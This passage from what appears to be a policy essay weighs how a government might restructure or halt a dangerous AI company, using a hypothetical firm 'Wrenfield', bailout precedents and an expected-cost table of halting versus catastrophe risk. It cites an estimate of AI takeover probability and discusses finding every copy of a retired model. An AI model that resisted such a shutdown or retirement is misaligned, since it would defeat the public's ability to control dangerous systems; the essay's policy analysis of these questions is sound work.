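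Restructuring Wrenfield would be legally harder than restructuring GM. Wrenfield can pay its debts, so a judge might dismiss a bankruptcy filing, and the government could not rely on a section 363 sale. The government would need the shareholders' agreement or a new law. Shareholders might agree if they received shares in both companies and thought the suspension would otherwise continue.

Separating the models could be difficult too. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) points out that an AI company's assets may combine its own code and data with parts it licenses or that depend on other firms' infrastructure. Wren 4 might need a data set that Wrenfield has no right to transfer. Retiring Wren 5 would be harder than closing a production line, because anyone with a copy and enough computers could run it. Investigators would have to find every copy, and New Wrenfield's engineers would still remember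 how they built it.

Restructuring could also make a rich company poor within a year or two. Suppose Wrenfield had revenue of $50 billion a year, including $20 billion from Wren 5, and spent $40 billion. Without Wren 5, New Wrenfield would start with $30 billion of revenue. Even if it cut spending to $33 billion, it would lose $3 billion a year, and more as customers left for newer models. The government would then have the same power over New Wrenfield that it had over GM, but would also face the same pressure to pay for a rescue.

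The split would therefore work best as a temporary arrangement while New Wrenfield built a safer successor. If it could not build one, the restructuring would become a slow shutdown.

### When stopping is the better choice

Suppose that halting a dangerous AI company would cost the economy $200 billion, and that the feared catastrophe would cost $50 trillion, a little less than half of the world's annual output. With these illustrative figures, keeping the company open is cheaper only if it adds less than a 0.4 percent chance of catastrophe ($200 billion divided by $50 trillion).

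| Added chance of catastrophe | Expected loss from staying open | Cost of a halt | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $50 billion | $200 billion | Stay open |
| 0.4% | $200 billion | $200 billion | Equal |
| 1% | $500 billion | $200 billion | Halt |

The value of a halt depends on how much risk the company adds to what would exist without it. If closing the company lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, because a careless competitor takes its customers, that reduction of 0.2 percentage points is worth $100 billion, half of what the halt costs. Halting all the leading developers might then make more sense than closing one of them.

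If restructuring itself costs $50 billion, a halt costs $150 billion more, and restructuring is the better choice only if the restructured company adds less than 0.3 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Short halts are much easier to justify. If a full year's halt costs $200 billion, a week's costs about $4 billion, which is worth spending if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.008 percentage points. Governments should therefore be quick to pause a model they suspect is dangerous while they investigate, even if they are slow to close a company.

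Some people who study these risks think they are far above 0.4 percent. The AI Futures Project suggests, as an example, limiting each leading company to about a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe per month. One month of operation at that limit would fail the test in the table. The group accepts such a high limit only because its example assumes that the chance of an AI takeover is 75 percent if development continues at full speed and about 40 percent under its proposed rules. For comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

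Nobody can measure the risk precisely enough to distinguish 0.2 percent from 0.6 percent, but that uncertainty is not a good reason to keep going. If officials think the added risk is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 2 percent, the average is 1.05 percent, and a halt is the better choice. They can also reverse a halt if they turn out to be wrong.

This calculation shows which choice would be better for a state, but the state may choose differently. The losses from a halt would be immediate and visible, while nobody would see any catastrophe it prevented. The Chrysler decision suggests that politicians find it hard to ignore people whose losses are easy to identify. Officials would probably keep a dangerous AI company open at risks well above 0.4 percent until a disaster happened, and afterward they might close a company at risks well below that.
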